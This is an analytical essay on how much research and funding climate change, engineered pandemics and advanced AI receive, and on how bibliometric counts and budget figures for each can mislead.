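# How Much Research Climate Change, Engineered Pandemics and Advanced AI Receive, and Why It Differs

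## What is compared and how research effort is counted

Climate change, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are three of the dangers scholars discuss when they ask what could kill people on a worldwide scale or end civilization. An engineered pandemic begins when people accidentally or deliberately release a pathogen they have modified or made. The concern about advanced AI is that people could misuse very capable systems or lose control of them. Climate change has by far the largest research literature of the three, but some scholars of catastrophe expect more of the danger to come from new technology. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) linked most of the biggest risks to future technological breakthroughs, such as advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence.

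That paper, due to appear in the journal *Global Policy* in 2013, also contains a comparison that other writers have repeatedly quoted and checked. Bostrom charted how many papers Scopus, a large database of academic publications, listed in August 2012 for the search phrases "dung beetle", "snowboarding", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". Dung beetles had about 900 papers and human extinction had fewer than 50. He found it "striking how little academic attention these issues have received" compared with less important topics. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he had already claimed, without giving a count, that there was more scholarly work on the habits of the dung fly than on existential risks (roughly, threats to the whole future of humanity).

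Two later works checked the original comparison. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good), used Google Scholar in February 2019 and counted only papers from 2018 onward. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory* that sharply criticizes Bostrom, used Scopus, as the original had, in March 2020.

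| Search | Dung beetles | The risk | Beetle papers per risk paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopus, August 2012, "human extinction" | about 900 | under 50 | over 18 |
| Google Scholar, February 2019, "human extinction" | 1,830 | 449 | 4.1 |
| Same day, adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" | 1,830 | 940 | 1.9 |
| Same day, also adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts | 1,830 | 1,180 | 1.6 |
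| Scopus, March 2020, "human extinction" | 2,103 | 100 | 21 |

Every comparison found more results for beetles than for human extinction, but the ratio ranged from 21 to 1 down to less than 2 to 1. The three Google Scholar rows come from the same database on the same day, so they differ only because of the search words. Between the two Scopus searches, the counts for both topics at least doubled and the ratio hardly changed. This fits ÓhÉigeartaigh's remark in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that academic attention to human extinction has grown over the last several decades, though by this measure it has not grown faster than attention to beetles.

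### What a keyword search gets wrong

The forum post describes several attempts to widen the search to see whether papers on risk could outnumber those on dung beetles, and these attempts show how false hits get in. Dropping "global" from "global catastrophic risk" almost closed the gap, but "catastrophic risk" is an insurance term, used mostly for hurricanes, droughts and other regional hazards. Adding "mass extinction" produced more than twice as many results as the beetle search, but nearly all of those papers were natural history. Excluding Google Scholar's citation-only entries reduced the beetle count from 1,830 to 1,080 and barely changed the count for the longest risk search, which put risk ahead. In a sample of papers from each side, all the beetle papers were about dung beetles, but many of the risk papers had nothing to do with risks to humanity. Without those irrelevant papers,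 the beetle count was higher again.

Some published counts are probably wrong for a similar reason. *Endgame Philosophy* reports 66,809 results for "human extinction" in JSTOR, a library of mainly humanities and social science journals, compared with the 100 in Scopus. The JSTOR figure is half the library's total for "extinction" alone (134,089), which suggests that the search picked up any text containing both words, not just the phrase. The chapter gives a little over 100 results for "existential risk" in each database, much closer to the Scopus figure for "human extinction".

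Even careful searches return many irrelevant publications. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, keeps a bibliography of the field and uses a machine-learning classifier to predict which new keyword-search results belong in it. CSER's *Machine Learning* page estimates that, at one setting, the classifier marks 1,278 unread publications as relevant and about 307 of them are, so roughly three in four are false hits.

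A search can also miss relevant papers, and this error is harder to notice because the missing papers never appear in the results. An engineer working on faster vaccine production and a glaciologist studying how quickly an ice sheet could break up may both be doing work that bears on a catastrophe, but neither has a reason to write "human extinction" in an abstract. Bostrom conceded in a footnote to his beetle remark that although treatments of existential risk as such are rare, a great deal of academic literature bears on individual risks. His 2002 paper describes the literature on nuclear war as vast.

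*Endgame Philosophy* takes this point further. It found 7,166 Scopus papers on genocide, reports similarly large literatures on nuclear war, pandemics and genetically engineered bioweapons, and argues that research appears scarce because Bostrom's search terms were selective. This seems right as a criticism of the search phrase but is less convincing as a reply to his broader complaint. Most research on genocide is not about a threat to everyone alive, and how much it would help against such a threat is a matter of judgment that database counts can't settle.

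### Two kinds of risk

Part of that dispute is about definitions. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills a significant fraction of humanity or does comparable damage worldwide. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of comparable size. Bostrom defines existential risk using two scales, scope and severity. Scope runs from personal through local and global to "pan-generational", meaning that almost all future generations are affected. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Existential risks are those with pan-generational scope and crushing severity. A fatal car crash and a genocide are both crushing, but neither is existential because the scope of the first is personal and that of the second is local.

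CSER needed thresholds for its bibliography that a reader could apply to an abstract. It calls a risk catastrophic if it causes at least about 10 million deaths, and existential if it causes human extinction or the collapse of civilization. Neither threshold quite matches the definitions above. Ten million people is about one in 800 of those now alive, which is small for "a significant fraction of humanity". A collapse from which people later recovered would be existential for CSER but not for Bostrom, who requires the loss to be permanent.

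A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe on any of these definitions, but it would not be an existential one in Bostrom's sense if the survivors rebuilt. A count of research on existential risk can therefore leave out most work on pandemics and climate change, while a count of research on global catastrophes includes much more of it.

### Narrow and broad counts

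A narrow count includes only work whose main subject is the risk itself, while a broad count also includes work that is relevant to the risk but aimed at something else. Bostrom's count of 50 papers is narrow and crude.

CSER's bibliography is a narrow count made with much more care. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The team ran the search terms behind an older bibliography in Scopus, then looked for publications that were in both the older bibliography and Scopus but that their search had missed. For each of these they added a term that would catch it, unless every available term was too general. They also searched the reference lists of papers, so a paper that cites a work on "human extinction" can turn up even if it never uses the phrase. In the first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts,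 judging each relevant or irrelevant against written criteria.

Those criteria are strict. They include a paper on the probability that an asteroid kills everyone, but not one on the geological traces of a past impact. They include a paper on climate change only if it treats climate change as a global catastrophe, which must exclude the great majority of climate science. The screeners did not always agree, which Shackelford and colleagues attribute partly to the field's "blurry boundaries" and partly to differences in training and worldview. Other narrow counts draw the boundary differently and use other databases. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers 3,437 documents.

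A broad count is difficult because there is so much research. CSER repeats an earlier verdict that the literature on specific risks such as climate change is "too voluminous to catalogue", and gives this as one reason for limiting its main bibliography to general work. Shackelford and colleagues make the same point about the field as a whole, which is young but already has an overwhelming volume of relevant research in AI, biosecurity, climate science, ecology and philosophy.

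Research on engineered pandemics is especially hard to count because it is spread across several categories. CSER's scheme puts synthetic biology and genetic engineering under technological collapse, biological weapons under war or terrorism, and natural diseases such as influenza under biological disaster. A researcher who counts only one of these categories will miss relevant work in the other two.

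Both narrow and broad counts can be useful, but comparing a narrow count for one risk with a broad count for another is misleading. For example, dividing the number of papers with "climate change" in their abstracts by the number about losing control of highly capable AI gives an enormous ratio. Much of it would come from the difference in definition, since the first count includes studies of crop yields and bird migration while the second leaves out nearly all of computer science.

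### Papers, money and people

Papers are an output of research, while money and working time are inputs, and the two kinds of measure can give quite different pictures of the same field. A laboratory experiment may cost a thousand times as much as a philosophical essay, yet each counts as one paper. Some work produces no papers because a government keeps it secret or a company keeps it in-house. The forum post qualifies its own count by noting that governments and others outside academia probably spend far more time and money on human extinction than on dung beetles.

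Inputs such as money and staff are also hard to compare, because organizations describe their budgets differently and a salary buys more research in one country than in another. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice to people who want to do good, offers a rough way to put money and staff on one scale. Its table equates one full-time worker with about $100,000 a year and keeps that rate up to a million workers and $100 billion. Where the two measures disagree, the larger one determines the score, on the grounds that it must account for most of the resources.

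Research is also only one part of what people spend on a problem, as climate change shows most clearly. Climate research is the study of the climate, its impacts and the possible responses to it. Climate finance is money spent on cutting emissions or adapting to warming, and most of it is investment in projects such as wind farms, rail lines and flood defenses. These projects may draw on earlier research and prompt more of it, but building them is not research. Someone who divides the world's climate finance by the salaries of AI safety researchers is therefore mostly comparing investment in infrastructure with spending on research.

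Climate finance belongs in a measure of how much the world is doing about climate change, but the equivalent figure for pandemics then has to include vaccine stockpiles and disease surveillance as well as laboratory grants. A comparison of how much research each risk receives has to exclude climate finance, stockpiles and surveillance.

### Neglectedness

People count these resources partly to decide where more of them should go. The usual framework for that decision has three factors: scale, tractability and neglectedness, which is how few resources a problem receives. 80,000 Hours credits the framework to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and developed it further with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* notes that other writers use "importance" and "tractability" for what 80,000 Hours calls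 "scale" and "solvability".

In the quantitative version each factor is a ratio, and the essay *Against neglectedness*, which disputes how much weight the last one should carry, sets out their units. Scale is the good done for each percent of the problem solved. Tractability is the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that one extra dollar (or one extra worker) brings about. Multiplied together, the middle terms cancel:

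$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

Suppose one problem receives $10 million a year and another receives $1 billion. An extra $1 million raises the first budget by 10 percent and the second by 0.1 percent. If the two problems are equal in scale and tractability, the extra money does 100 times as much good when spent on the first. Using neglectedness this way assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar achieves less than the one before because people take the best opportunities first.

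Multiplying the three factors only works if they all describe the same problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, as malaria does next to global health, and that a motivated person could make a problem look better or worse by redefining it. With AI, someone could easily get too high a product by taking the scale from everything that might go wrong with the technology but the neglectedness from the few researchers who work on loss of control.

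Work that helps with a problem without being aimed at it needs separate treatment. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where few people study the causes directly and most of the progress has probably come from general biomedical research. The organization usually counts only direct effort under neglectedness and adjusts for indirect effort under tractability, because doubling direct effort will solve less of what remains if others have already tried many of the promising approaches. A narrow count can therefore be right for the formula, as long as the tractability estimate allows for indirect work. This adjustment could be large for engineered pandemics. Bostrom argued in 2002 that measures that contain ordinary epidemics, such as disease monitoring and drug stockpiles, would also reduce the risk from engineered ones.

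## The literature and public programs on climate change

Several teams have made broad counts of the scientific papers on climate change, and their figures for similar years differ by a factor of about four.

### Why the counts differ

Khojasteh, Haghani and colleagues made one of the more selective counts in *Climate change science is evolving toward adaptation and mitigation solutions*. They found 129,494 articles from 1990 to 2021 in the Web of Science, a database of academic journals similar to Scopus. They included any article with a distinctive climate change term in its title, and every article in specialist climate journals. For journals that only sometimes publish on climate, they accepted a broader set of title words.

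Khojasteh later sent data through 2024 to Report Earth, a climate science newsletter. Its article *The overwhelming growth of climate change science* reports a new total of over 179,000 studies, with more than 14,000 appearing each year. The update added roughly 49,500 studies, which would be about 16,500 a year for 2022–2024, so it probably also added some articles from before 2022.

*A topography of climate change research* (Callaghan, Minx and Forster, 2020) reports a much larger count of 406,191 documents in the same database up to the end of 2018, about half of them from the last five years of that period. According to Report Earth, the paper's figure for 2018 alone is over 40,000, whereas Khojasteh and colleagues' average for 2016–2021 is about 9,600 a year.

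Callaghan told Report Earth that the main difference seemed to be where each team had looked for its search terms. Searching only titles finds work that "really puts climate change front and center". Searching abstracts and keywords as well adds papers that mention climate change but are mainly about something else, though Callaghan thought these might still be relevant.

Other counts suggest that this effect is large. Clarivate, the company behind the Web of Science, found about 34,000 papers from 2000–2019 with "climate change" in the title. *China's Climate Change Research Contributions from a Global Perspective* (Budian and Baark, 2025) reports 297,682 English-language articles in Scopus from 2000–2023 with the phrase in the title, abstract or keywords, nearly nine times as many. The four extra years and the different database explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.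 *Thirty years of climate change research* (Debernardi, Seeber and Cattaneo, 2023) already reported 193,471 publications in Scopus for 1990–2020, using the phrases "climate change" and "global warming".

The choice of search terms also affects the count. Callaghan's team reused a query from *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics* (Haunschild, Bornmann and Marx, 2016). Haunschild and his colleagues first searched for papers with "climate change" or a close variant in the title and found 29,396. They then used the most common keywords from those papers to make a longer list of terms, including "greenhouse gas" and "global temperature", and searched titles, abstracts and keywords for them. They also included any paper with the letters "climat" in its title or keywords, after removing false hits such as "acclimatization". This brought the total to 222,060 papers for 1980–2014.

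Fu and Waltman (2021), in *A large-scale bibliometric analysis of global climate change research*, searched titles and abstracts but used only seven phrases, all variations on climate change, climate variability and warming. They found 122,815 articles for 2001–2018, while Callaghan and colleagues found about 375,000 for the same years in the same database. Both teams searched abstracts, so the threefold gap must come from Callaghan's wider list of terms, the keyword fields, and Fu and Waltman's exclusion of reviews and conference papers. Callaghan's explanation therefore probably accounts for much of the difference between his count and Khojasteh's, but it can't account for all of it.

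| Count | Database and years | What the team searched | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarivate | Web of Science, 2000–2019 | One phrase in titles | about 34,000 |
| Fu and Waltman | Web of Science, 2001–2018 | Seven phrases in titles and abstracts | 122,815 |
| Khojasteh and colleagues | Web of Science, 1990–2021 | Titles, plus all of the specialist journals | 129,494 |
| Debernardi and colleagues | Scopus, 1990–2020 | Two phrases | 193,471 |
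| Haunschild and colleagues | Web of Science, 1980–2014 | Many terms in titles, abstracts and keywords | 222,060 |
| Budian and Baark | Scopus, 2000–2023 | One phrase in titles, abstracts and keywords | 297,682 |
| Callaghan and colleagues | Web of Science, to 2018 | Haunschild's query | 406,191 |

Even the largest of these counts omits some research. The omissions Callaghan and colleagues list are small journals, some books, most reports published outside journals, and papers that bear on climate without mentioning it, such as some work on energy policy. Haunschild and colleagues point out that a search can't be both complete and free of irrelevant papers, because any change that improves one makes the other worse.

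When comparing risks, a title search is better for estimating how many papers are mainly about climate change, while an abstract search is better for estimating how much research touches on it. Both cover climate change in general, not just climate change as a catastrophe, so they are broader than the kind of count CSER made.

Both are also small compared with science as a whole. Report Earth cites a National Science Foundation figure of over 3 million research publications worldwide in 2022. Of that total, 14,000 papers a year is about half a percent and 40,000 is a little over one percent.

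### How fast the literature has grown

Khojasteh and colleagues found average growth of 10.3 percent a year over 1990–2021. They convert this into a doubling time with the usual formula:

$$d = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1.103)} \approx 7.1 \text{ years}$$

Haunschild and colleagues found that the number of climate papers doubled every five to six years between 1980 and 2014. Modern science as a whole is estimated to grow by 4.1 percent a year, doubling every 17.3 years.

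The wider counts have probably grown faster than research effort, partly because the Web of Science generally includes abstracts only from 1991 onward, so a search of abstracts misses many older papers. Callaghan's count rises from 1,167 papers for 1986–1989 to 8,539 for 1990–1994, and some of that increase must be due to the database. A search based on titles, like Khojasteh's, avoids this problem.

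Labeling may also have raised the count of climate papers. Haunschild and colleagues note that researchers in neighboring disciplines tend to relate their topics to climate even when their papers mainly deal with something else. If more of them do this now than in 1990, the count goes up without any new research on climate. The Zika virus might be an example. Callaghan and colleagues found it in the titles or abstracts of 182 climate papers from 2014–2018 and in none before. Some of those papers must study how warming spreads the disease, but others may be ordinary Zika research with a sentence about climate. Nobody has measured how much of the growth comes from labeling, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it, since the title-based count has also grown much faster than science in general.

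### What the papers are about

Natural science dominates. Callaghan and colleagues assign about 66 percent of their documents to the natural sciences, 26 percent to engineering and technology, and 10 percent each to agricultural and social science. Medicine has about 2 percent and the humanities 1 percent. (The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some publications belong to more than one discipline.)

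Much of the natural science on climate change is about living things rather than the atmosphere. Fu and Waltman mapped the literature by grouping terms that tend to appear in the same papers. The largest of their five fields is the ecology of climate change, with terms such as "bird", "tree species", "rice" and "maize". The other four are physical science, the climates of the distant past, climate technology and climate policy. Haunschild and colleagues divided the literature differently, but they also found that the largest subfield covers plants, soils, forests and farming, closely followed by climate modeling.

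Khojasteh and colleagues found that every major area of climate research grew, but physical science grew more slowly than work on impacts, adaptation (coping with warming) and mitigation (limiting it). From 1990–2009 to 2010–2015, the keywords "adaptation", "mitigation", "vulnerability" and "food security" rose in the rankings. The keywords "carbon dioxide", "methane" and "nitrous oxide" became less prominent, which the team links to progress in understanding where these gases come from and where they go. Fu and Waltman report a similar shift from the climate system toward technology and policy.

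Reviews differ somewhat on how much of the literature deals with mitigation. Khojasteh and colleagues describe it as relatively limited, though growing, but the topics in Callaghan's larger collection include cement, hydrogen, electric vehicles, buildings, and membranes for separating gases. This is probably because engineers name the material or device in the title and mention greenhouse gases only in the abstract, which a title search doesn't cover. If so, the title-based count understates research on solutions in particular.

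Comparatively little of this literature, on any of the counts, concerns extreme warming.

### The IPCC

Most of this growth came after 1988, when the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to give governments the scientific and economic knowledge they would need for climate policy. The IPCC reviews published research and does not conduct its own. Its first assessment report came out in 1990, and the sixth began to appear in 2021. Since 2001, its three working groups have covered the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation, respectively.

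The IPCC's reports are closely tied to diplomacy. Khojasteh and colleagues credit the 1995 report with laying the foundation for the Kyoto Protocol and the 2013–2014 report with preparing the ground for the Paris Agreement. A scientist who studies sea level or wheat therefore has known readers in government and knows roughly when a paper must appear to be included in the next report.

Researchers appear to write with the IPCC in mind. The most frequent term in Fu and Waltman's map is "panel", which mostly refers to the IPCC. Khojasteh and colleagues say that agriculture and food security began to receive urgent attention after an IPCC expert meeting in Ireland in 2015. Callaghan and colleagues found papers on scenarios (the sets of assumptions about future emissions that modelers share) in the middle of their map, between research communities that otherwise have little in common.

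It's much harder to show that the IPCC increased the total amount of research. Khojasteh and colleagues' growth rates for the periods between reports vary a lot:

| Period between IPCC reports | Average growth in papers per year |
|---|---|
| 1990–1995 | 15.7% |
| 1995–2001 | 6.0% |
| 2001–2007 | 7.9% |
| 2007–2014 | 15.0% |
| 2014–2021 | 7.3% |

Output grew quickly after the first report, when the literature was still small, and again after the fourth, which called the warming of the climate system unequivocal. It grew at about half that rate or less after the others. Matthew England, one of Khojasteh's coauthors, told Report Earth that the growth instead reflects how much the climate itself is changing. National funding was also rising in some countries during the fast growth after 2007, so the timing doesn't separate these causes.

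The literature has also outgrown the IPCC's capacity to use it. According to Callaghan and colleagues, the number of studies cited in IPCC reports has fallen from 60 percent to 20 percent of the number in the Web of Science. Engineering and agricultural science are underrepresented among the citations. Papers on buildings and on biochar (charcoal that can store carbon in soil) are more than three times as common in the literature as in the reports. This part of the literature has evidently grown quickly without much direct attention from the panel, though the researchers may still have hoped that the IPCC would cite them.

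### The American program and its budget

The United States went further and wrote climate research into law. The fullest government account is the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025). The program began as a presidential initiative in 1989, and Congress established it in law with the Global Change Research Act of 1990. The Act covers "global change", which includes oceans, land productivity, atmospheric chemistry and ecosystems as well as climate.

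The Act requires the government to coordinate this research across its agencies and to produce a strategic plan every ten years, a report to Congress every year, and a scientific assessment at least every four years. Hundreds of experts write the scientific assessment, called the National Climate Assessment, which describes the effects of climate change on each region of the country. There have been five, in 2000, 2009, 2014, 2017–2018 and 2023. The second was years late, and a federal court ruled that the delay violated the law and ordered the administration to comply. The assessment therefore has some protection that most research programs don't, because an administration that stops producing it can be sued.

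The program has no central budget and no authority over what agencies spend. Congress gives money directly to the agencies (15 take part), and each of them decides which of its activities to report as a contribution. The program then adds up the answers. These are the results in millions of 2023 dollars, from the figures that the Congressional Research Service compiled:

| Agency | FY1990 | FY2010 | FY2020 | FY2021 | FY2023 |
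|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 763 | 1,350 | 1,597 | 1,727 | 1,774 |
| National Science Foundation | 86 | 384 | 267 | 709 | 836 |
| Commerce | 28 | 434 | 333 | 478 | 588 |
| Energy | 78 | 205 | 278 | 328 | 380 |
| Interior | 20 | 76 | 41 | 222 | 252 |
| Agriculture | 33 | 133 | 121 | 127 | 198 |
| Health and Human Services | – | 5 | 11 | 31 | 187 |
| All others | 20 | 81 | 29 | 31 | 32 |
| Total | 1,028 | 2,668 | 2,677 | 3,653 | 4,247 |

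The most recent official figure for federal research on global change is about $4.2 billion, for fiscal year 2023. NASA accounted for 42 percent of it and the National Science Foundation for another 20 percent. Most of the Commerce Department's share goes through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

This figure is a reasonable measure of research, as distinct from climate finance, because it excludes spending on things like wind farms and sea walls. But it also excludes the cost of satellites and other observing systems, without which much of the research would be impossible, and the Department of Defense hasn't reported its share in recent years. Most engineering work on cleaner energy seems to fall outside the total too, because the law defines global change research as the study of how the Earth system works and how people affect it. However, the total does include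 research on ecosystems and land that has little to do with climate.

Reported spending was flat in real terms between 2010 and 2020, then rose by 36 percent in a single year. The National Science Foundation and the Department of the Interior account for nearly two thirds of that increase, and Interior's figure rose to more than five times the previous year's. Agencies don't usually expand their research that quickly, and they choose what to report, so some of the jump is probably existing work that they began to count as climate spending.

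### China and the European Union

No comparable total exists for the world. Budian and Baark instead looked at which funders are acknowledged in climate papers. The National Natural Science Foundation of China came first, with 8.3 percent of the climate papers published between 2000 and 2023, and the US National Science Foundation came second, with 5.6 percent. These are shares of papers, not money, so NASA, which reports more than twice as much climate spending as the National Science Foundation, can rank lower if it funds expensive projects.

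China's rise is recent, and government policy seems to have contributed a lot to it. Before 2009, its foundation paid for one or two projects a year on climate policy. The government then made "Energy and Climate Change" a funding priority in its five-year plan for 2011–2015, and the number of projects rose to 30 in 2011. Budian and Baark attribute 28.9 percent of the English-language papers from 2000–2023 to the United States and 15.3 percent to China, but in 2023 China published more than the United States for the first time. Their count leaves out papers in Chinese, so it understates Chinese research.

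The regulation behind Horizon Europe, the European Union's research program for 2021–2027, calls for at least 35 percent of the budget to contribute to climate objectives. With a budget of about €95 billion, that comes to roughly €33 billion, or nearly €5 billion a year. The annual amount is similar to the American figure but covers a much broader category than research on how the Earth is changing, because it counts spending that contributes to climate goals, including the development of cleaner technology.

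The European target also covers only part of what Europe spends, since national governments have their own research budgets. Khojasteh and colleagues attribute 40 percent of all climate publications from 1990 to 2021 to Europe, 28 percent to North America and 19 percent to Asia.

Where people do climate research seems to depend more on money than on exposure to the danger. Debernardi and colleagues note that India, among the countries most threatened by climate change, produces a third as many climate papers as the United Kingdom despite having about twenty times the population.

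### Cuts in the United States, 2025–2026

The second Trump administration began dismantling the American program within months of taking office. In February 2025, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, it restricted American scientists' participation in a planning meeting for the next IPCC assessment. NASA's chief scientist lost a planned role helping to lead the IPCC working group on mitigation. In April the administration reportedly canceled the contract that staffed the program's coordination office, and it dismissed the people writing the sixth National Climate Assessment, which by law is due in 2027. By July 2 the program's website was offline.

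The coordination office had a budget of $8.1 million in fiscal year 2020, about 0.3 percent of what the agencies reported spending on research that year. In 2022 it was staffed by 25 contractors and three employees on loan from agencies. Closing the office saved little money and didn't directly stop any agency from funding research, but it removed the people who coordinated the agencies' work and helped produce the assessment.

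The administration also tried to cut the research itself. Its budget request for fiscal year 2026 included about $3.9 billion for science at NASA, a little over half of the $7.3 billion for the year before. These sums follow from Hill Heat's *House Appropriations Committee* (2025), which lists how the committee's bill of July 2025 compared with the request and with current funding. The committee, which had a Republican majority, proposed smaller reductions than the White House wanted for NASA science:

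| | House committee, FY2026 | Change from FY2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NASA science | $6.0 billion | down 18% |
| National Science Foundation | $7.0 billion | down 23% |
| NOAA | $5.8 billion | down 6% |

Congress then moved further from the request in January 2026, when negotiators from both parties agreed on a budget package. According to Eos' *Science escapes largest cuts in latest budget bills*, the package largely rejected the proposed cuts and preserved most of the funding for key programs in space, weather, climate, energy and the environment. It went to the president on January 22.

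These sums all cover more than climate research. NASA's science budget also pays for telescopes and planetary probes, and the National Science Foundation supports every field from mathematics to psychology. An agency could therefore spend less on climate even if its total stayed the same. The spending figures in the program's annual reports to Congress used to show this kind of change, but they stop at fiscal year 2023, so it's hard to say how much federal climate research has shrunk. The evidence suggests that Congress prevented most of the cuts the White House had requested, but that the administration seriously damaged the parts of the system it controlled directly.

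That damage continued in 2026. Waldman (2026) reported in July, in *The administration has a new climate change office*, that the administration had reconstituted the office behind the National Climate Assessment and put a critic of climate science in charge. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, describe a proposal the administration issued on August 25 that would weaken the role of the 2023 assessment in federal policy and planning. Former leaders of the program objected in *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (Climate.us, 2026), defending the process that had produced the assessment as rigorous. The Act still requires the government to give Congress a new assessment in 2027, and one written under the new leadership might meet the deadline but differ considerably from the first five.

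The Straits Times' *Trying to bury the science*, a news agency report from August 2026, describes several other changes in how the government publishes and uses climate science. NOAA stopped coordinating the Arctic Report Card, which it had published every year since 2006, but said the earlier data would stay public. The National Academy of Sciences, which is independent of the government, removed a chapter on climate from its online manual for judges after the president attacked it, and said it would have the chapter reviewed. In February, the administration had rescinded the 2009 endangerment finding, which held that greenhouse gases threaten human health and was the basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions.

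Scientists outside the government have replaced some of what was lost. In April 2025, a new alliance of American universities and research institutions, hosted by the American Geophysical Union, began nominating experts for the next IPCC assessment. The Congressional Research Service thinks such an arrangement could preserve some American participation but may leave the country less able to coordinate its input and promote its research priorities. In 2026, researchers who had lost their positions published the first paper in a series called the U.S. Climate Collection, according to UA.News' *Dismissed scientists in the US publish climate change report*, which relays an article in *Rolling Stone*. The paper reviews what scientists have learned since the 2023 assessment and doesn't claim to replace the federal report.

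The paper counts can't yet show how the cuts have affected research. Khojasteh's updated data end in 2024, before the cuts, and papers often appear years after the grants that paid for them. The American share of the literature was already falling as other countries published more, so even a large drop in American output might only slow the growth of the world total.

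## Papers and money for pandemics and biological weapons

Research on engineered pandemics is part of pandemic preparedness, the work of preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks that could spread worldwide, whatever their origin. Pandemic preparedness is itself part of infectious disease research, which also covers problems such as malaria, tuberculosis and hospital infections. Only a small part of pandemic preparedness deals with deliberate and engineered threats, such as biological weapons or a modified virus that escapes from a laboratory.

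Scientists published several hundred thousand papers on COVID-19 in roughly the first three years of the pandemic. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is comparable to the 406,191 documents on climate change that Callaghan and colleagues found for all years up to 2018. People who call pandemic research neglected must therefore mean something narrower than the whole field.

### Papers on bioterrorism and biosecurity

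Research on engineered pandemics is the smallest of the three fields. *Global trends in bioterrorism and biosecurity research publications (1997–2025)* (Mulakoli, Gesaka and Mbataru, 2026) counted 1,222 English-language articles, reviews and conference papers in Scopus, or about 42 a year. The United States produced 570, nearly half, followed by the United Kingdom with 66 and China with 52. The two institutions with the most papers were American government bodies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with 30 and the Army's infectious disease institute with 29.

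Output rose sharply from about 2000 and peaked at 112 papers in 2004. Mulakoli and colleagues attribute the peak to the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which someone mailed spores to news outlets and two senators, infecting 22 people and killing five. A delay of about three years is plausible because governments had to create programs before researchers could win grants and do the work. From 2017 onward, researchers published between 28 and 41 papers a year, and COVID-19 brought only a slight increase.

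That small response to the pandemic says a lot about the search. To appear in the results, a paper had to contain at least one term from each of two groups:

- "bioterrorism", "biological terrorism" or "biological warfare"
- "biosecurity", "biosafety" or "biodefense"

A search like this finds only papers that use a word from each group, so it misses papers on bioterrorism that use no word from the other group. It also misses biosecurity papers without any mention of terrorism or warfare, such as a study of how well companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Neither group includes "biological weapon", "dual-use", "gain-of-function" (a label for experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily) or "pandemic".

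There was probably a good reason to require both groups. Sharma et al. use "biosafety" for efforts to reduce accidental exposure to biological organisms and "biosecurity" for efforts to reduce their misuse, but many other authors use the words differently. Biosecurity often means keeping pests and animal diseases off farms, and biosafety can mean the regulation of genetically modified crops. Joining the two groups with "or" would have brought in thousands of papers on these subjects. A better search might have accepted every paper on bioterrorism, but papers on biosecurity only if they also mentioned human pathogens.

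The count also seems to include news articles, which Mulakoli and colleagues meant to exclude. The second most prolific author in their results, with 13 items, is Martin Enserink, a journalist at *Science*. Other reporters appear in the top ten, and *Science* itself accounts for 60 records. Some of the 2004 peak may therefore be journalism about the new biodefense programs.

This field includes work on biological weapons that can't cause pandemics, so even a perfect count of it wouldn't measure research on engineered pandemics. The most cited paper in the collection, with 1,485 citations, is a 2001 assessment of botulinum toxin as a weapon. Botulism and inhaled anthrax don't spread from person to person, so an attack with either could kill many people but couldn't start a pandemic. The 1,222 records are best read as an undercount of work on deliberate biological threats. They contain an unknown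 and probably small amount of work on the pathogens that most worry scholars of catastrophe.

Mulakoli and colleagues add that Scopus may miss publications in other languages, as well as government reports and policy papers, which matter a lot in this field.

### What the United States spends

Spending figures have the same problem of definition. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts American spending on biodefense at $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026. Biodefense here means government work to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. For current figures, the article refers readers to the Biodefense Budget Breakdown, a tally by the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security think tank. *Introducing CSR’s new Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (Regan, 2023) describes the tally as an account of total biodefense investments in the federal budget, so the count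 is deliberately broad.

The government's own figure is about half as large. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) gives $12.1 billion for fiscal year 2022 and a request of $11.3 billion for 2023, while the Council's tally for 2023 was about $24.3 billion. The budget office asked departments to identify every program that served the national biodefense strategy. If a program served it only in part, officials estimated what percentage of its money to include. They left out classified programs and emergency COVID-19 money. Counting whole programs gives a much higher total than counting only a percentage of each, which may explain much of the difference.

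Biodefense is mostly a health program rather than a military one. In the official count for 2022, the Department of Health and Human Services accounts for 68 percent of the funding, the Department of Defense for 11 percent and the Agency for International Development for 10 percent.

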